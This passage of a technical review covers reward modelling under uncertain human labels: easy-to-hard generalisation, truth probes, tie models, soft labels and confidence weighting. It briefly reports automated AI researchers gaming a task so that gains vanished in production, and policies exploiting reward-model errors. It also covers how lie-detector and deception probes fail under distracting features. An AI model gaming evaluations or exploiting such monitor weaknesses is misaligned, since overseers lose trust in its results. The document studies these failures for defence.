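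Results from reinforcement learning are similarly mixed. Chen and colleagues conclude that models trained on easy mathematics struggle with harder problems, while those trained on hard problems also do well on easy ones. In *OMEGA* (2025), training on levels 1 and 2 of a set of mathematics problems improved results at level 3, but the gains levelled off as problems got harder. In one comparison, accuracy at level 5 stayed at 3%. *Chart-RL* (2026) trained models to answer questions about charts. Training on easy tasks lowered scores on two benchmarks by about 1%, while training on hard tasks raised them by 17% and 12%.

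### Why the results differ

Most of the failures concern models that solve problems, whereas a reward model only has to judge solutions. Sun, Yu and colleagues argue that judging is easier and so generalises better. Easy problems may also be less useful in reinforcement learning because common methods compare several attempts at the same problem, and the model learns nothing if all of them are right. In *Chart-RL*, accuracy on the easy tasks quickly reached about 90%, leaving little to learn. A reward model can still learn from an easy problem as long as its training data include wrong solutions. The results from Chen and colleagues, *OMEGA* and *Chart-RL* are therefore weak evidence that a reward model trained on easy problems would fail.

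The starting model's existing knowledge probably also matters. If easy labels work by prompting a model to use knowledge it already has, they should work best on questions that are hard for people but not for the model. Many of Hase and colleagues' college-level questions may be of this kind. Kordi and colleagues' hardest groups were built from questions that most models get wrong, so there is less knowledge to draw on. This explanation fits both sets of results, but neither team tested it by varying difficulty for people separately from difficulty for models.

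Kordi and colleagues compared their estimates of how hard questions are for language models with school grade, expert ratings, the number of reasoning steps and other human measures of difficulty, and mostly found weak correlations or none. The strongest were 0.56 for answer length in MATH and 0.49 for the number of steps in word problems. One question in the hardest tenth of the school science dataset, meant for third-graders, asks what happens to a rolling ball when a force pushes it in the direction it is already moving. Two language models with over 70 billion parameters got it wrong.

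When a reward model is trained only on labels people felt sure about, the missing labels are for problems that people find hard. Labellers would find the rolling ball easy, so a pair about it would probably stay in the training data. In this respect, splitting problems by school grade or competition level matches the reward model's situation better than splitting them by language models' mistakes. But a developer should measure difficulty for both people and models, and report separately on the problems that neither the labellers nor the starting model can solve, since those are the worrying cases.

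The experiments largely agree that the difference in difficulty between training and test problems also matters. Hase and colleagues recovered 97% of the performance gap on college questions with high-school examples, 74% with eighth-grade ones and 57% with third-grade ones. The eighth-grade and third-grade examples came from a different dataset, so part of the drop may be due to a change in subject or style. In Chen and colleagues' small model, the share recovered on level 5 was 90% after training on level 3 and 40% after training on level 1. Kordi and colleagues found the same pattern across most of their datasets. Sun, Yu and colleagues tested only a step from levels 1–3 to levels 4–5, so their modest success is little evidence about larger jumps.

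Testing a reward model therefore requires more than a single split into easy and hard problems. With five levels of difficulty, a developer could train reward models on level 1, levels 1–2 and levels 1–3, using the same number of pairs each time, and test each one on every higher level. If the share recovered is 90% one level up but 40% three levels up, the reward model may be good enough for problems slightly beyond the labellers' reach, but its scores on much harder ones need another check. The result will probably also depend on the subject, so a good result in mathematics is a poor substitute for a test on legal advice or research plans.

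## Why a good test result may not carry over to cases nobody can check

Tests of easy-to-hard generalisation use problems with known answers as stand-ins for cases that nobody can check. For example, a competition problem might stand in for an uncheckable proof, or an exam question for a research plan. Whether the result carries over depends on which features of the real cases the stand-ins lack.

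Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, describe the same problem for tools meant to detect AI systems that deliberately mislead people. They accept that a detector trained on simple examples might generalise to serious ones, but argue that nobody can currently show that it does, because the test would need serious examples with trustworthy labels. Developers would want evidence of generalisation before taking a costly step, such as pausing a deployment, based on a detector's output.

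### Probes trained on easy labels or none

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) identifies three properties that real hard cases often have and common benchmarks lack. The cases may contain a feature more noticeable to the model than truth, nearly all the training examples may belong to one class, and some questions may have no definite answer. The researchers built datasets with each property and tested existing methods on them.

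Most of the methods were linear probes. As a language model reads a text, it produces lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, much like a reward model's scoring layer on top of a frozen language model. The researchers gave the model each claim twice, ending once in a word such as "True" and once in "False", and recorded the activations at the last word. From each version's activations, they subtracted the average for its ending, so that the difference between the two versions would mostly reflect whether the claim was correct. The probe turned this difference into a truth score.

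The easy-to-hard probe learned its weights from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. The other methods were given no labels. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for weights that give the two versions of a claim confident, opposite scores. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the differences between versions vary most. Bootstrapped prompting uses no probe. It repeatedly shows the model examples with the labels the model gave them in the previous round.

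A probe trained without labels may separate true claims from false ones without indicating which group is which. The researchers chose whichever labeling of the two groups gave the higher AUROC, which requires knowing the answers. The test results therefore relied partly on information that would be unavailable in cases nobody can check.

### A feature more noticeable than truth

For the first property, the researchers used GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, and asked which of two solutions was more correct. In one version, the prompt mentioned that a professor had given an answer, which matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the solution's tense changed it by less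 than 2.

The methods also confused the target with other features that occur naturally in the data. When the task was to judge whether political statements were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their correctness. When the task was to find sexually explicit comments from a news site, most methods' answers matched toxicity at least about as well as explicitness.

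In the earlier example, the training pairs didn't determine the weights on fluency and accuracy because the two always went together. Here, the number comparisons didn't link professors with truth, yet the easy-to-hard probe also did worse when the professor appeared. So a developer can't find every such feature by looking for correlations in the training data.

Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods follow whichever feature is most salient to the model, but infer salience from the results and don't measure it separately. So the idea doesn't yet predict which features will cause trouble in a new model.

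### Training sets with few bad examples

For the second property, the task was to spot harmful computer commands. Each example was a ten-step sequence in which an AI agent either did an ordinary job or tried to download and run malware. When 99% or 100% of the training sequences were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75. It reached 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter version of the language model Llama 3.1. The imbalance couldn't affect it, because it was trained only on number comparisons. With the 8-billion-parameter version it reached only 0.67, although CCS reached 0.75 with that model when the training set was balanced.

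It is encouraging that labels about the size of numbers can help detect malware. But a weaker model had written at least one step in 58% of the safe sequences and in none of the malicious ones, so part of the 0.87 may come from recognising that model's commands. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), the team's shorter account of the work, also gives distracting features such as length as the reason the unsupervised methods did poorly even with balanced data.

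On the maths problems, CCS and PCA did worse when every training solution was correct, but as well or better when every one was wrong. The researchers had expected both extremes to hurt performance.

An imbalance between positive and negative examples seems less harmful when the labels are right. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes on one to ten positive examples to detect spam and dishonest answers. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than as many negatives as positives, raised the average AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on both tasks. With 50 or more positives, the advantage nearly disappeared.

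Preference pairs always contain a winner and a loser, so the imbalance in these experiments has no exact equivalent in reward modelling. The closest equivalent is a kind of failure that rarely appears in the pairs, such as a well-hidden security flaw. Keeping only the pairs that people feel sure about could make such failures even rarer in the training data.

### Questions with no right answer

To test the third property, Canavan and colleagues mixed maths solutions with political claims that have no factual answer, for instance about how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, wrong ones very low scores, and political claims something in between. They measured this as follows:

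relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

G is the set of maths scores and P is the set of political scores. Var is the variance, or how widely the scores spread, and μ is their average. If the maths scores have a variance of 4, the political scores have a variance of 1, and both have the same average, the result is 2 / (2 + 0.5), or 80%. It is 50% if the two sets have the same distribution, and lower if the political scores are more spread out or the averages are far apart.

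Every method scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on maths. When the average scores for maths and politics are equal, 60% means that the standard deviation of the maths scores is only about 22% larger than that of the politics scores. CCS had learned to tell maths from politics, which gave the two topics different average scores. Bootstrapped prompting treated political claims like factual ones and marked all the liberal answers as correct.

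A probe did well when trained with the right answers and a target of 0.5 for political claims, so the model's activations contained the information that the other methods failed to find. The political claims resemble divided pairs. The experiment didn't include questions that have an answer the model doesn't know, so it doesn't show how confident the methods would be on those.

### Partial remedies and limits

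Canavan and colleagues also tried two remedies. They combined 128 or 256 probes, weighting each by its agreement with the others or by its performance on the easy labels, and they trained a single probe on the easy labels and the CCS objective together. Only the combined PCA probes tracked factual correctness over political leaning on the political statements, but they didn't solve the problem with the news comments, and no method did well on all three challenges.

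The team did not fine-tune whole models or test weak-to-strong methods, and it acknowledges that some datasets are artificial, especially the mixture of maths and politics. The Llama models date from 2024 and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. Most importantly here, the experiments used probes and prompts, not reward models trained on preferences, and real preference datasets are far more varied than a list of number comparisons. The results are better used as a list of things to test than as an estimate of how often reward models fail.

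### Reward models that favour internet-like text

In *Generalization Analogies*, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023) tested reward models with a view to training data that includes only cases where humans feel confident. Nobody can check how a reward model trained on such data handles the missing cases, so they proposed testing on many loosely similar changes between training and test data, much as engineers test aircraft parts in wind tunnels. They built 69 pairs, each with a training set and a different test set. In some pairs the two sets covered very different subjects, such as cooking and mathematics. Others tested for a particular failure.

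A reward model based on LLaMA-30B did well when the only challenge was that the training and test subjects were very different. After training on Python programming, it judged answers about US history with 84% accuracy. But reward models trained on ordinary instructions often preferred a disobedient response when the prompt mentioned a reward for disobeying. In a simplified example, the user asks for the name of an animal that barks, says not to use capital letters, and adds that a reply in capitals would earn $100.

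The researchers compared the reward model with a baseline that had no preference training and picked whichever response was more predictable to the language model. The reward model made the same choice as this baseline on 70% of the test examples and was right on only 66%. They concluded that reward models tend to favour personas that resemble internet text over responses that follow the instructions.

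The cause is unclear. If the reward model had just learned predictability as a shortcut from the training pairs, it should have shared the most mistakes with the baseline where predictability had worked best in training. That relationship was weak (correlation 0.2).

Larger models did better on test sets that were very different from the training data, but on average no better on those designed to expose failures. Accuracy on familiar data was also a poor guide to which training method to use. When training and test examples came from the same dataset, standard fine-tuning averaged 94%, while a method that draws on the model's existing internal representations averaged 86%. On 15 difficult combinations of training and test data, the second method improved on the baseline by 12% and fine-tuning by 4%, out of a possible 48% or so. The second method was still close to chance or worse on six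 of the 15.

Newer reward models also have similar biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) finds that reward models built on Llama differ systematically in their values from those built on Google's open Gemma models, even after controlling for the source and amount of preference data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models favour length, structure, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy more than people do.

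### Building a more realistic test

A stand-in test should include pairs in which a noticeable feature favours the wrong response, and the developer should report the results on those pairs separately. Suppose a reward model picks the right solution 95% of the time when the professor agrees with it and 55% of the time when the professor agrees with the wrong one. If both kinds of pair are equally common, the overall accuracy is a respectable 75%.

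A developer can also rewrite only one response and keep everything else the same. *DynaCF* (2026) describes rewriting the preferred response to neutralise its formatting, length or tone while keeping the content, then measuring how much its margin over the rejected response changes. If the margin goes from 1.2 to −0.3, it has changed by 1.5 and the preference has flipped. *DynaCF* gives pairs with no valid rewrite a sensitivity of zero. In a test, it would be better to count these pairs separately, because the zeros make the reward model look more stable than it is.

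*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a reward model's bias towards length can shift optimisation pressure onto related features, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. A developer who tested only length would see an improvement and miss this shift, so it helps to test several features together.

The balance of cases should be realistic too, because the usefulness of a warning depends on how common bad cases are, which AUROC doesn't take into account. Suppose a developer flags outputs with low scores, which catches 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones. If half of all outputs are harmful, about 95% of the flagged outputs are harmful. If one in 100 is harmful, only about 15% of the flagged outputs are. The test set can contain extra harmful cases to make the measurement precise, provided the developer then recalculates the result for the expected rate.

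A developer could write equally well-argued responses on opposite sides of questions with no right answer, then compare the margins between their scores with the margins on checkable questions. Adding questions that have an answer but can't be settled from the information given would also help, because Canavan and colleagues' political claims cover only questions with no right answer.

The test cases should also differ in more than difficulty. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares reward models' accuracy on familiar data, on paraphrased or translated responses, and on new subjects. A reward model might be accurate on a new subject but fail on a new style, so the worst result matters as well as the average.

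The training set for such a test must contain none of the cases in question. Clymer and colleagues found that replacing just six of 650 training examples with examples from the test distribution often changed the outcome completely. A few stray hard pairs could therefore make a reward model look as if it had generalised unaided. But added examples don't always change the outcome. A reward model that had learned to prefer short responses kept doing so even when 10% of its training examples favoured long ones.

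Finally, the developer should hold back at least one test until the end. In April 2026 Anthropic reported an experiment on a weak-to-strong chat task in which two human researchers recovered at best 23% of the gap in a week, and Claude models working as automated researchers raised this to 97%. According to The Decoder, the gains disappeared in production. In a technical post on the project, Anthropic says that the automated researchers gamed the task in unexpected ways, and that designing tests people can optimise against without overfitting is becoming the main bottleneck.

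### What a pass can rule out

A reward model that passes a test on cases people can check may still fail on cases they can't. If it makes no mistakes on 300 randomly chosen items, a developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on items of that kind is below about 1%, but this bound doesn't apply to other kinds of item. Developers can learn more from a failure. If a reward model favours a professor's wrong answer in school maths, there is little reason to trust it on research mathematics when the prompt mentions a famous name.

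Even on cases like those in the test, rare errors matter once a language model is optimised against the scores. Suppose the reward model wildly overrates one response in 1,000. A test of 300 responses would have a 74% chance of including none of these. But if best-of-N selection picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses to each prompt, nearly 10% of prompts would have at least one overrated response, which would probably be chosen. Clymer and colleagues make the same point about reinforcement learning, where a reward model has to generalise well in the worst case and not only on average.

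There may also be features that nobody has thought to test. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) gave eight existing probes true answers from a language model acting as a helpful assistant and false ones from the same model playing characters such as a flat-earther. Most probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94 AUROC. But only the false answers came with a prompt setting up a character, so a probe could score well by detecting that prompt. When the researchers put both true and false answers under the character's prompt, some probes fell below chance.

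They then built tests for three possible causes. In one, the model has to work out 7 + 6 and put the answer in square brackets, and the probe has to rank a correct answer in round brackets above a wrong one in square brackets. A probe that reads the model's reply to the question "Did you lie?" passed all three tests almost perfectly on Gemma 4. But with both answers under the character's prompt, it scored 0.171, far below chance. Something other than the three suspected causes must have made it fail, and the researchers don't know what.

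In ordinary use, a failure like this might give no sign. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using such methods to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways that people wouldn't notice. The weakness could stay hidden until the method failed catastrophically. A reward model has the same problem during reinforcement learning, because the average reward rises both when the outputs get better and when the language model finds responses that the reward model overrates.

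## Keeping unsure cases in the training data

One way to correct a reward model trained only on pairs where humans feel sure is to train it on the unsure pairs as well, instead of filtering them out. In the earlier fluency example, pairs in which fluency and accuracy conflict would determine how much each should count, which confident pairs could not do even if there were a million of them.

The developer still has to decide how to label these pairs, and each option rests on a different assumption about why people were unsure.

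### One pair and ten votes

Suppose six of ten labellers prefer response A and four prefer B. A majority label records the pair as a win for A, and the loss is −log sigmoid(m), where the margin m is A's score minus B's. The loss is 0.51 at a margin of 0.41, 0.05 at 3 and 0.00005 at 10. Because it keeps falling as the margin grows, only the other pairs or the end of training limit how far apart the scores move.

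A soft label of 0.6 keeps the minority's votes:

loss = −0.6 × log sigmoid(m) − 0.4 × log sigmoid(−m)

This loss is smallest when sigmoid(m) = 0.6, which gives a margin of log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The loss is 0.67 at that margin and rises to 1.25 at a margin of 3.

Entering the ten votes as ten separate examples gives the same average loss. A developer with only one vote per pair can get a similar effect by keeping every pair, because the network averages over similar pairs. Both methods assume that the voters are a fair sample of the people whose preferences matter.

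*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared soft labels with majority labels by training Bradley-Terry models on MultiPref and testing their predictions on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The Brier score, or average squared error of the predicted probabilities, was 0.236 with soft labels and 0.295 with majority labels. Always predicting 50% would score 0.25, which is better than the majority-label model's score.

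Both models did about equally well at best-of-N selection. But in reinforcement learning, results with the majority-label model quickly got worse as the language model exploited the reward model's errors, while the soft-label model held up better. One would expect this if soft labels mainly improve the size of the margins.

### Letting labellers call a tie

If labellers can call a tie, the reward model can predict three outcomes. The Rao-Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that people can't perceive small differences. A labeller picks a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α:

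P(A wins) = sigmoid(m − α)

P(B wins) = sigmoid(−m − α)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

The Davidson model, from 1970, assumes that allowing ties doesn't change the odds between the two responses, which stay at e^m to 1. A parameter ν sets how common ties are:

P(A wins) = e^(m/2) / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν)

P(tie) = 2ν / (e^(m/2) + e^(−m/2) + 2ν)

In both models, a tie is most likely at a margin of zero, so training on a tied pair pulls the scores together.

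How much harm dropping ties does depends on which model is right. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that once a labeller has picked a winner, the Rao-Kupper probabilities no longer follow the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The Davidson probabilities still do. The table shows the margin that an ordinary Bradley-Terry model would learn if the true margin were 1 and equally good responses tied half the time (α = log 3, ν = 1).

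| Treatment of ties | If Rao-Kupper is right | If Davidson is right |
|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 1.47 | 1.00 |
| Record them as an even split | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Make labellers guess | 0.77 | 0.50 |

Dropping ties can inflate margins, and counting ties as even splits shrinks margins. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (Liu, Ge and Zhu, 2024) proves the shrinkage for the Rao-Kupper model, assuming that labellers guess at random when they see a tie. A developer who has tie votes can fit both models and see which better predicts held-out votes.

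Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested both models with DPO in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*. In one experiment, they generated 32 translations of each Chinese sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. They used the two translations with the most different scores as a clear pair and the two with the closest scores as a tied pair.

A language model trained only on the clear pairs gave most new tied pairs a preference probability near 0 or 1. In the setting with the weakest drift penalty, its margins on these pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2. Adding tied pairs to the training data with the Rao-Kupper model reduced this to 1.3. Average margins on clear pairs also fell, from 8.2 to 2.9, but remained well above zero.

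This is unusually direct evidence that training only on confident cases can produce large margins on near ties. But it concerns the rewards implied by DPO, and the ties came from an automatic metric, not people.

Chen and colleagues also added the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, labelling the slightly higher-scoring translation as the winner. This lowered the standard deviation to 4.8 but made the translations worse. When they used either tie model instead, translation quality was about the same as with clear pairs alone, and the language model drifted less from its starting point. So keeping near ties can do harm if the developer labels them as wins.

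Research on image and video generation offers some support. *Reward Lightning* (2026) reports that ordinary Bradley-Terry training often produces sizeable margins between tied videos, while a model that allows for ties keeps those margins near zero. *SoliReward* (2025) pairs good videos with one another as ties. It argues that training only on winners and losers creates isolated spikes in the reward, which a video generator then exploits.

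A tie can also hide a trade-off, as when one edited image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025) enters such a pair in the training data twice, with opposite winners. For an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, this is the same as an even split. The reward model would need separate scores for the two qualities to preserve the trade-off.

Automated judges are a doubtful source of tie labels. When Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models to find ties among more than 160,000 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, one found 847 and the other 3,553.

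### Weighting by confidence

Another option is to keep every label but give the doubtful ones less influence, by multiplying each example's loss by a weight:

loss = sum of (weight × loss of the example)

Weighting a pair changes how much it matters relative to other pairs, but not the margin that fits it best. If the six-to-four pair has the majority label and a weight of 0.2, its loss still keeps falling however large the margin gets.

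Weights can matter more when each vote has its own. Suppose a vote's weight is 2c − 1, where c is the labeller's stated chance of being right, so that a pure guess has weight 0 and a certain answer has weight 1. If the six who chose A are 60% sure and the four who chose B are 90% sure, A gets a total weight of 1.2 and B gets 3.2. The best margin then changes from 0.41 to −0.98, which favours B.

That would be an improvement if the four had noticed an error the others missed. But if the six are 90% sure and the four are 60% sure, A's margin rises to 1.79. If the six were persuaded by a false claim, their confidence makes the mistake over four times as large. The method therefore assumes that surer labellers are more often right.

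AISI's research agenda lists as an open question whether weighting by people's stated confidence improves alignment. A developer could give less weight to choices a labeller was unsure about, or to labellers whose confidence is a poor guide to their accuracy. In the cases AISI asks about, there is a right answer and the AI system knows more than the labellers, so their confidence may be least reliable where weighting by it would be most useful.

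No published experiment seems to have tested this with people's own confidence ratings. The closest evidence from people is about how strongly they prefer one response to another. Kaufmann and colleagues got only a small, statistically insignificant gain from using this information. Wang and colleagues tripled the loss for the strongest preferences in HelpSteer2-Preference, arguing that labelling errors are more common among slight ones.

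*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) criticises such numbers as arbitrary. It describes another scheme that turns four levels of strength into soft labels of 0.95, 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65, which correspond to margins from 2.94 down to 0.62. It recommends learning the values from the data with ordinal regression, a standard method for ordered categories.

In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) used a model's confidence instead. They trained a small language model on 30% of the human labels in a dataset, had it label the remaining pairs, and trained a larger model on its labels. They either kept only the 30% of its labels with the highest confidence or kept them all and weighted each by 2p − 1, where p was the small model's probability for its chosen response.

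They measured how often a separate reward model preferred the larger model's responses after preference training to its responses before. The average over six comparisons was 72.3% with weighting and 68.5% with filtering. Weighting scored higher in all six, but more than half of its advantage came from one comparison, in which it scored 70.8% and filtering scored 58.7%.

However, the weighted method also beat training on all the human labels in most comparisons, and letting weights fall to zero worked better than keeping every weight at half or more. These results, which come from single runs, support reducing the influence of doubtful labels but not removing them entirely.

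Other methods base the weight on the votes. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) gives less weight to pairs on which labellers disagree, which for divided pairs is a weaker version of the original filter. It leaves tie votes out of its measure of agreement, since a neutral vote doesn't conflict with a vote for either side.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) also proposes giving less weight to labellers who answer inconsistently and to items where people's answers change with the wording of the question. These seem like better reasons to reduce weight than disagreement alone, because two groups can disagree while each answers consistently.

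### Predicting how much people disagree

A reward model can tell a near tie from an evenly divided pair by predicting a mean and a spread for each response instead of one score. The mean is how good people find the response on average, and the spread measures how much their opinions vary.

Zhang and colleagues built such a model. It treats the difference between two responses' rewards as normally distributed. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, one of up to 1.5 in either direction as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Suppose two responses have the same mean. The predicted votes then depend on the standard deviation of the difference:

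| Standard deviation | Tie | Slight preference | Strong preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 (near tie) | 79% | 21% | under 1% |
| 2.5 (divided pair) | 16% | 29% | 55% |

In both rows, each response wins half of the votes that aren't ties. The rows differ only in the ties and the strength of preferences, which many developers discard.

Training adjusts the means and spreads to match the full range of labellers' answers. It also accounts for people's tendency to judge similar responses alike. To find pairs that divided labellers, Zhang and colleagues looked for a small gap between the means and a large combined spread.

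On MultiPref, this raised the AUROC for finding divided pairs from 0.46, for a Bradley-Terry model trained on majority labels, to 0.62. On HelpSteer2, the best result came from a different model, which predicts how many people would give a response each rating from 1 to 5 and treats the response as divisive if both 1 and 5 are likely. Its AUROC was 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the best single-score model.

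The mean-and-spread model gave this extra information while predicting individual votes about as accurately as the Bradley-Terry models. But even an AUROC of 0.65 is probably good enough only for choosing pairs for someone to read, not for deciding automatically how to treat each pair.

Part of the improvement came from using the full labels. An earlier version that learned only from winners reached 0.55 on MultiPref and matched just 53% of votes.

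### Why the spread needs anchors

Learning from winners alone is hard because different means and standard deviations can predict the same votes. For the six-to-four pair, a mean difference of 0.25 with a standard deviation of 1 predicts 60% for A, and so does a mean difference of 2.5 with a standard deviation of 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all predicted preferences unchanged.

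This proof alone doesn't rule out learning which responses are more divisive, since rescaling everything doesn't change their order. But when Fang and colleagues trained a model on preferences alone to predict both a mean and a spread, the two remained strongly correlated, so the spread added little information beyond the mean.

To fix this, they add two anchors, fixed quality thresholds that sort individual responses into roughly bad, normal and good. Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. If a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the lower threshold and a 16% chance of exceeding the upper one, its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the chances are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. The two thresholds give two equations, which are enough to solve for the mean and standard deviation.

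Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with split votes: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The table shows the accuracy of 3-billion-parameter reward models trained on two of these datasets. RewardBench is a general benchmark for reward models.

| Training method | MultiPref: RewardBench | MultiPref: PPE-P | HelpSteer3: RewardBench | HelpSteer3: PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
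| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

The anchors raised accuracy considerably on RewardBench. On PPE-P the gains were small, and models trained on MultiPref did better with plain soft labels. The anchored models also did better in best-of-N selection and stayed stable during reinforcement learning.

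It is hard to tell how much of this comes from separating the mean from the spread, because the simpler methods in the comparison didn't have anchor labels. The labels in the table came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a language model that scored each response, and other versions used a larger DeepSeek model or an existing reward model. A fairer test would give an ordinary Bradley-Terry model the same labels. The source of the anchors also affects how to interpret the spread, because one judge's scores can't directly show how much people disagree. A developer who wants to measure disagreement should probably ask several people to sort the responses.

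### Modelling why a vote is missing

So far, every labeller has given some answer. When labellers can skip a pair, the developer can also model who skips and why.

Suppose that 60 of 100 labellers would prefer a refusal to a disturbing request and 40 would prefer an answer. If half of the first group find the request so upsetting that they skip it, the remaining votes are 30 to 40, and the reward model learns to favour the answer. A selection model, of the kind the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s, uses two linked equations:

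a vote exists if a + u > 0

the labeller prefers the refusal if m + e > 0

Here a is the general tendency to answer such pairs, and u and e are differences between labellers. In this example, labellers with a low u tend to have a high e, and the model estimates that link and corrects for it. The correction is reliable only if the data include something that affects skipping but not preferences, such as a bonus for answering that the developer offers to randomly chosen labellers. Otherwise it depends heavily on the assumed distributions of u and e.

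This method doesn't suit labellers who skip a pair because the two responses seem equally good. Their skips depend on how small the difference looks, whichever response it favours. The Rao-Kupper threshold fits them better, with skips treated as ties. Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi studied a similar situation in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* (2016), where labellers are more likely to abstain near the boundary between two categories. A learning algorithm can use these abstentions to help locate the boundary, which for preference pairs is where the two responses are equally good.

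The same treatment can produce a badly wrong margin when people skip because they lack knowledge. Suppose one program runs and another crashes. Of 100 labellers, 80 skip because they can't tell which is which, 15 pick the working program and 5 pick the other. Counting the 80 as an even split gives the working program 55% of the votes and a margin of 0.20. Ignoring them gives it 75% and a margin of 1.10. Discarding the skips but keeping the pair is better here, provided that the people who answered know more than those who didn't.

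### Choosing a method for each kind of case

| Method | Near tie | Divided pair | Beyond-competence case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tie outcome | Suits it well | Little help, since few people call a tie | Mistakes ignorance for equal quality |
| Soft label | Gives a small margin | Gives a smaller margin, but hides the conflict | Copies the labellers' errors |
| Confidence weight | Reduces the pair's influence | Little help if both sides are sure | Helps only if surer people are more often right |
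| Mean and spread | Predicts a small spread | Predicts a large spread | Predicts disagreement, not the answer |
| Model of missing votes | Treats skips as a sign of closeness | Can correct for one side skipping more | Can't supply knowledge that nobody has |

For near ties and pairs that divide people, a reward model should predict how people vote. A developer could start with soft labels, which need no change to the model. If the labels include ties and strengths of preference, the developer could then add a tie outcome or a spread.

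When a question is beyond the labellers' competence, a reward model that predicts their votes perfectly has learned what they believe or doubt, which may differ from the truth. If most labellers prefer a wrong answer, a soft label still trains the model to score that answer higher, though by a smaller margin than a hard label would. It may be better to keep these questions and replace their labels.

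### Putting hard questions back

In *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025) used a weak language model in place of human labellers. The weak model answered each mathematics question ten times, and they measured its confidence as the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. They kept the questions on which its confidence was high and trained a stronger model on its solutions to them.

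A stricter filter made the remaining answers more accurate but also removed hard questions. On a scale from 1 to 5, average difficulty fell from 3.48 with no filter to 2.66 when all ten answers had to agree. The share of questions about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Past a certain point, stricter filtering made the trained model worse.

To recover the lost questions, the researchers had the newly trained strong model answer them several times. They kept the answers it gave consistently, added them to the first set, and trained a fresh copy of the strong model on both. With Llama 3 models on GSM8K, accuracy was 75.2% without filtering, 80.3% with the filtered questions and 81.5% after adding the recovered ones. With DeepSeek models, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.1% and then 72.9%.

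Most of the improvement therefore came from filtering. With Llama 3, recovering the hard questions added only about 16 correct answers out of 1,319. This second step also needed reliable labels. When the team put the discarded questions back with all of the strong model's answers, accuracy stayed the same or fell at each of the four filter settings.

The experiment used problem solutions instead of preferences, but it supports treating a hard question separately from its unreliable label. Its remedy still leaves out questions that the strong model answers inconsistently and accepts wrong answers that the model gives consistently.

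## Getting better labels for hard cases

Putting hard cases back into the training data helps only if someone can label them well. Careful labeling is expensive, so a developer first has to choose which cases to label this way.

### Choosing the cases

One way to find hard pairs is to train copies of the reward model on the same data from different random starting weights, then look for pairs where the copies disagree. In the fluency example, two reward models that agreed on every confident pair gave the hard pair margins of +1 and −2. A developer who ranked unlabelled pairs by how much the copies' margins differed would find that pair without knowing the right answer.

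Reward models that start from the same language model may share its biases and so agree on the same wrong answer. In their 2017 experiments, Christiano and colleagues chose which video clips to label by how much the reward models disagreed, and reported that this made results worse on some tasks.

Labelling a random share of cases is therefore useful too. Suppose a developer can afford careful labels for 1,000 of 10,000 pairs. They draw 200 at random, then take the 800 on which copies of the reward model disagree most. If the reward model is wrong on 12% of the random pairs and 35% of the other 800, its error rate on the whole pool is about 12%, give or take 4.5 percentage points. Averaging over all 1,000 labels would give a misleading 30%. The random pairs are also the most likely place to find mistakes that all the copies share.

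Another approach is to find pairs that resemble the reward model's known mistakes. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this over eight rounds, drawing on a collection of 40 million public preference pairs. In each round they trained a reward model on pairs that language models had labelled, and tested it on a smaller set that people had labelled carefully. For each test pair, they then retrieved up to k similar pairs from the unverified pool:

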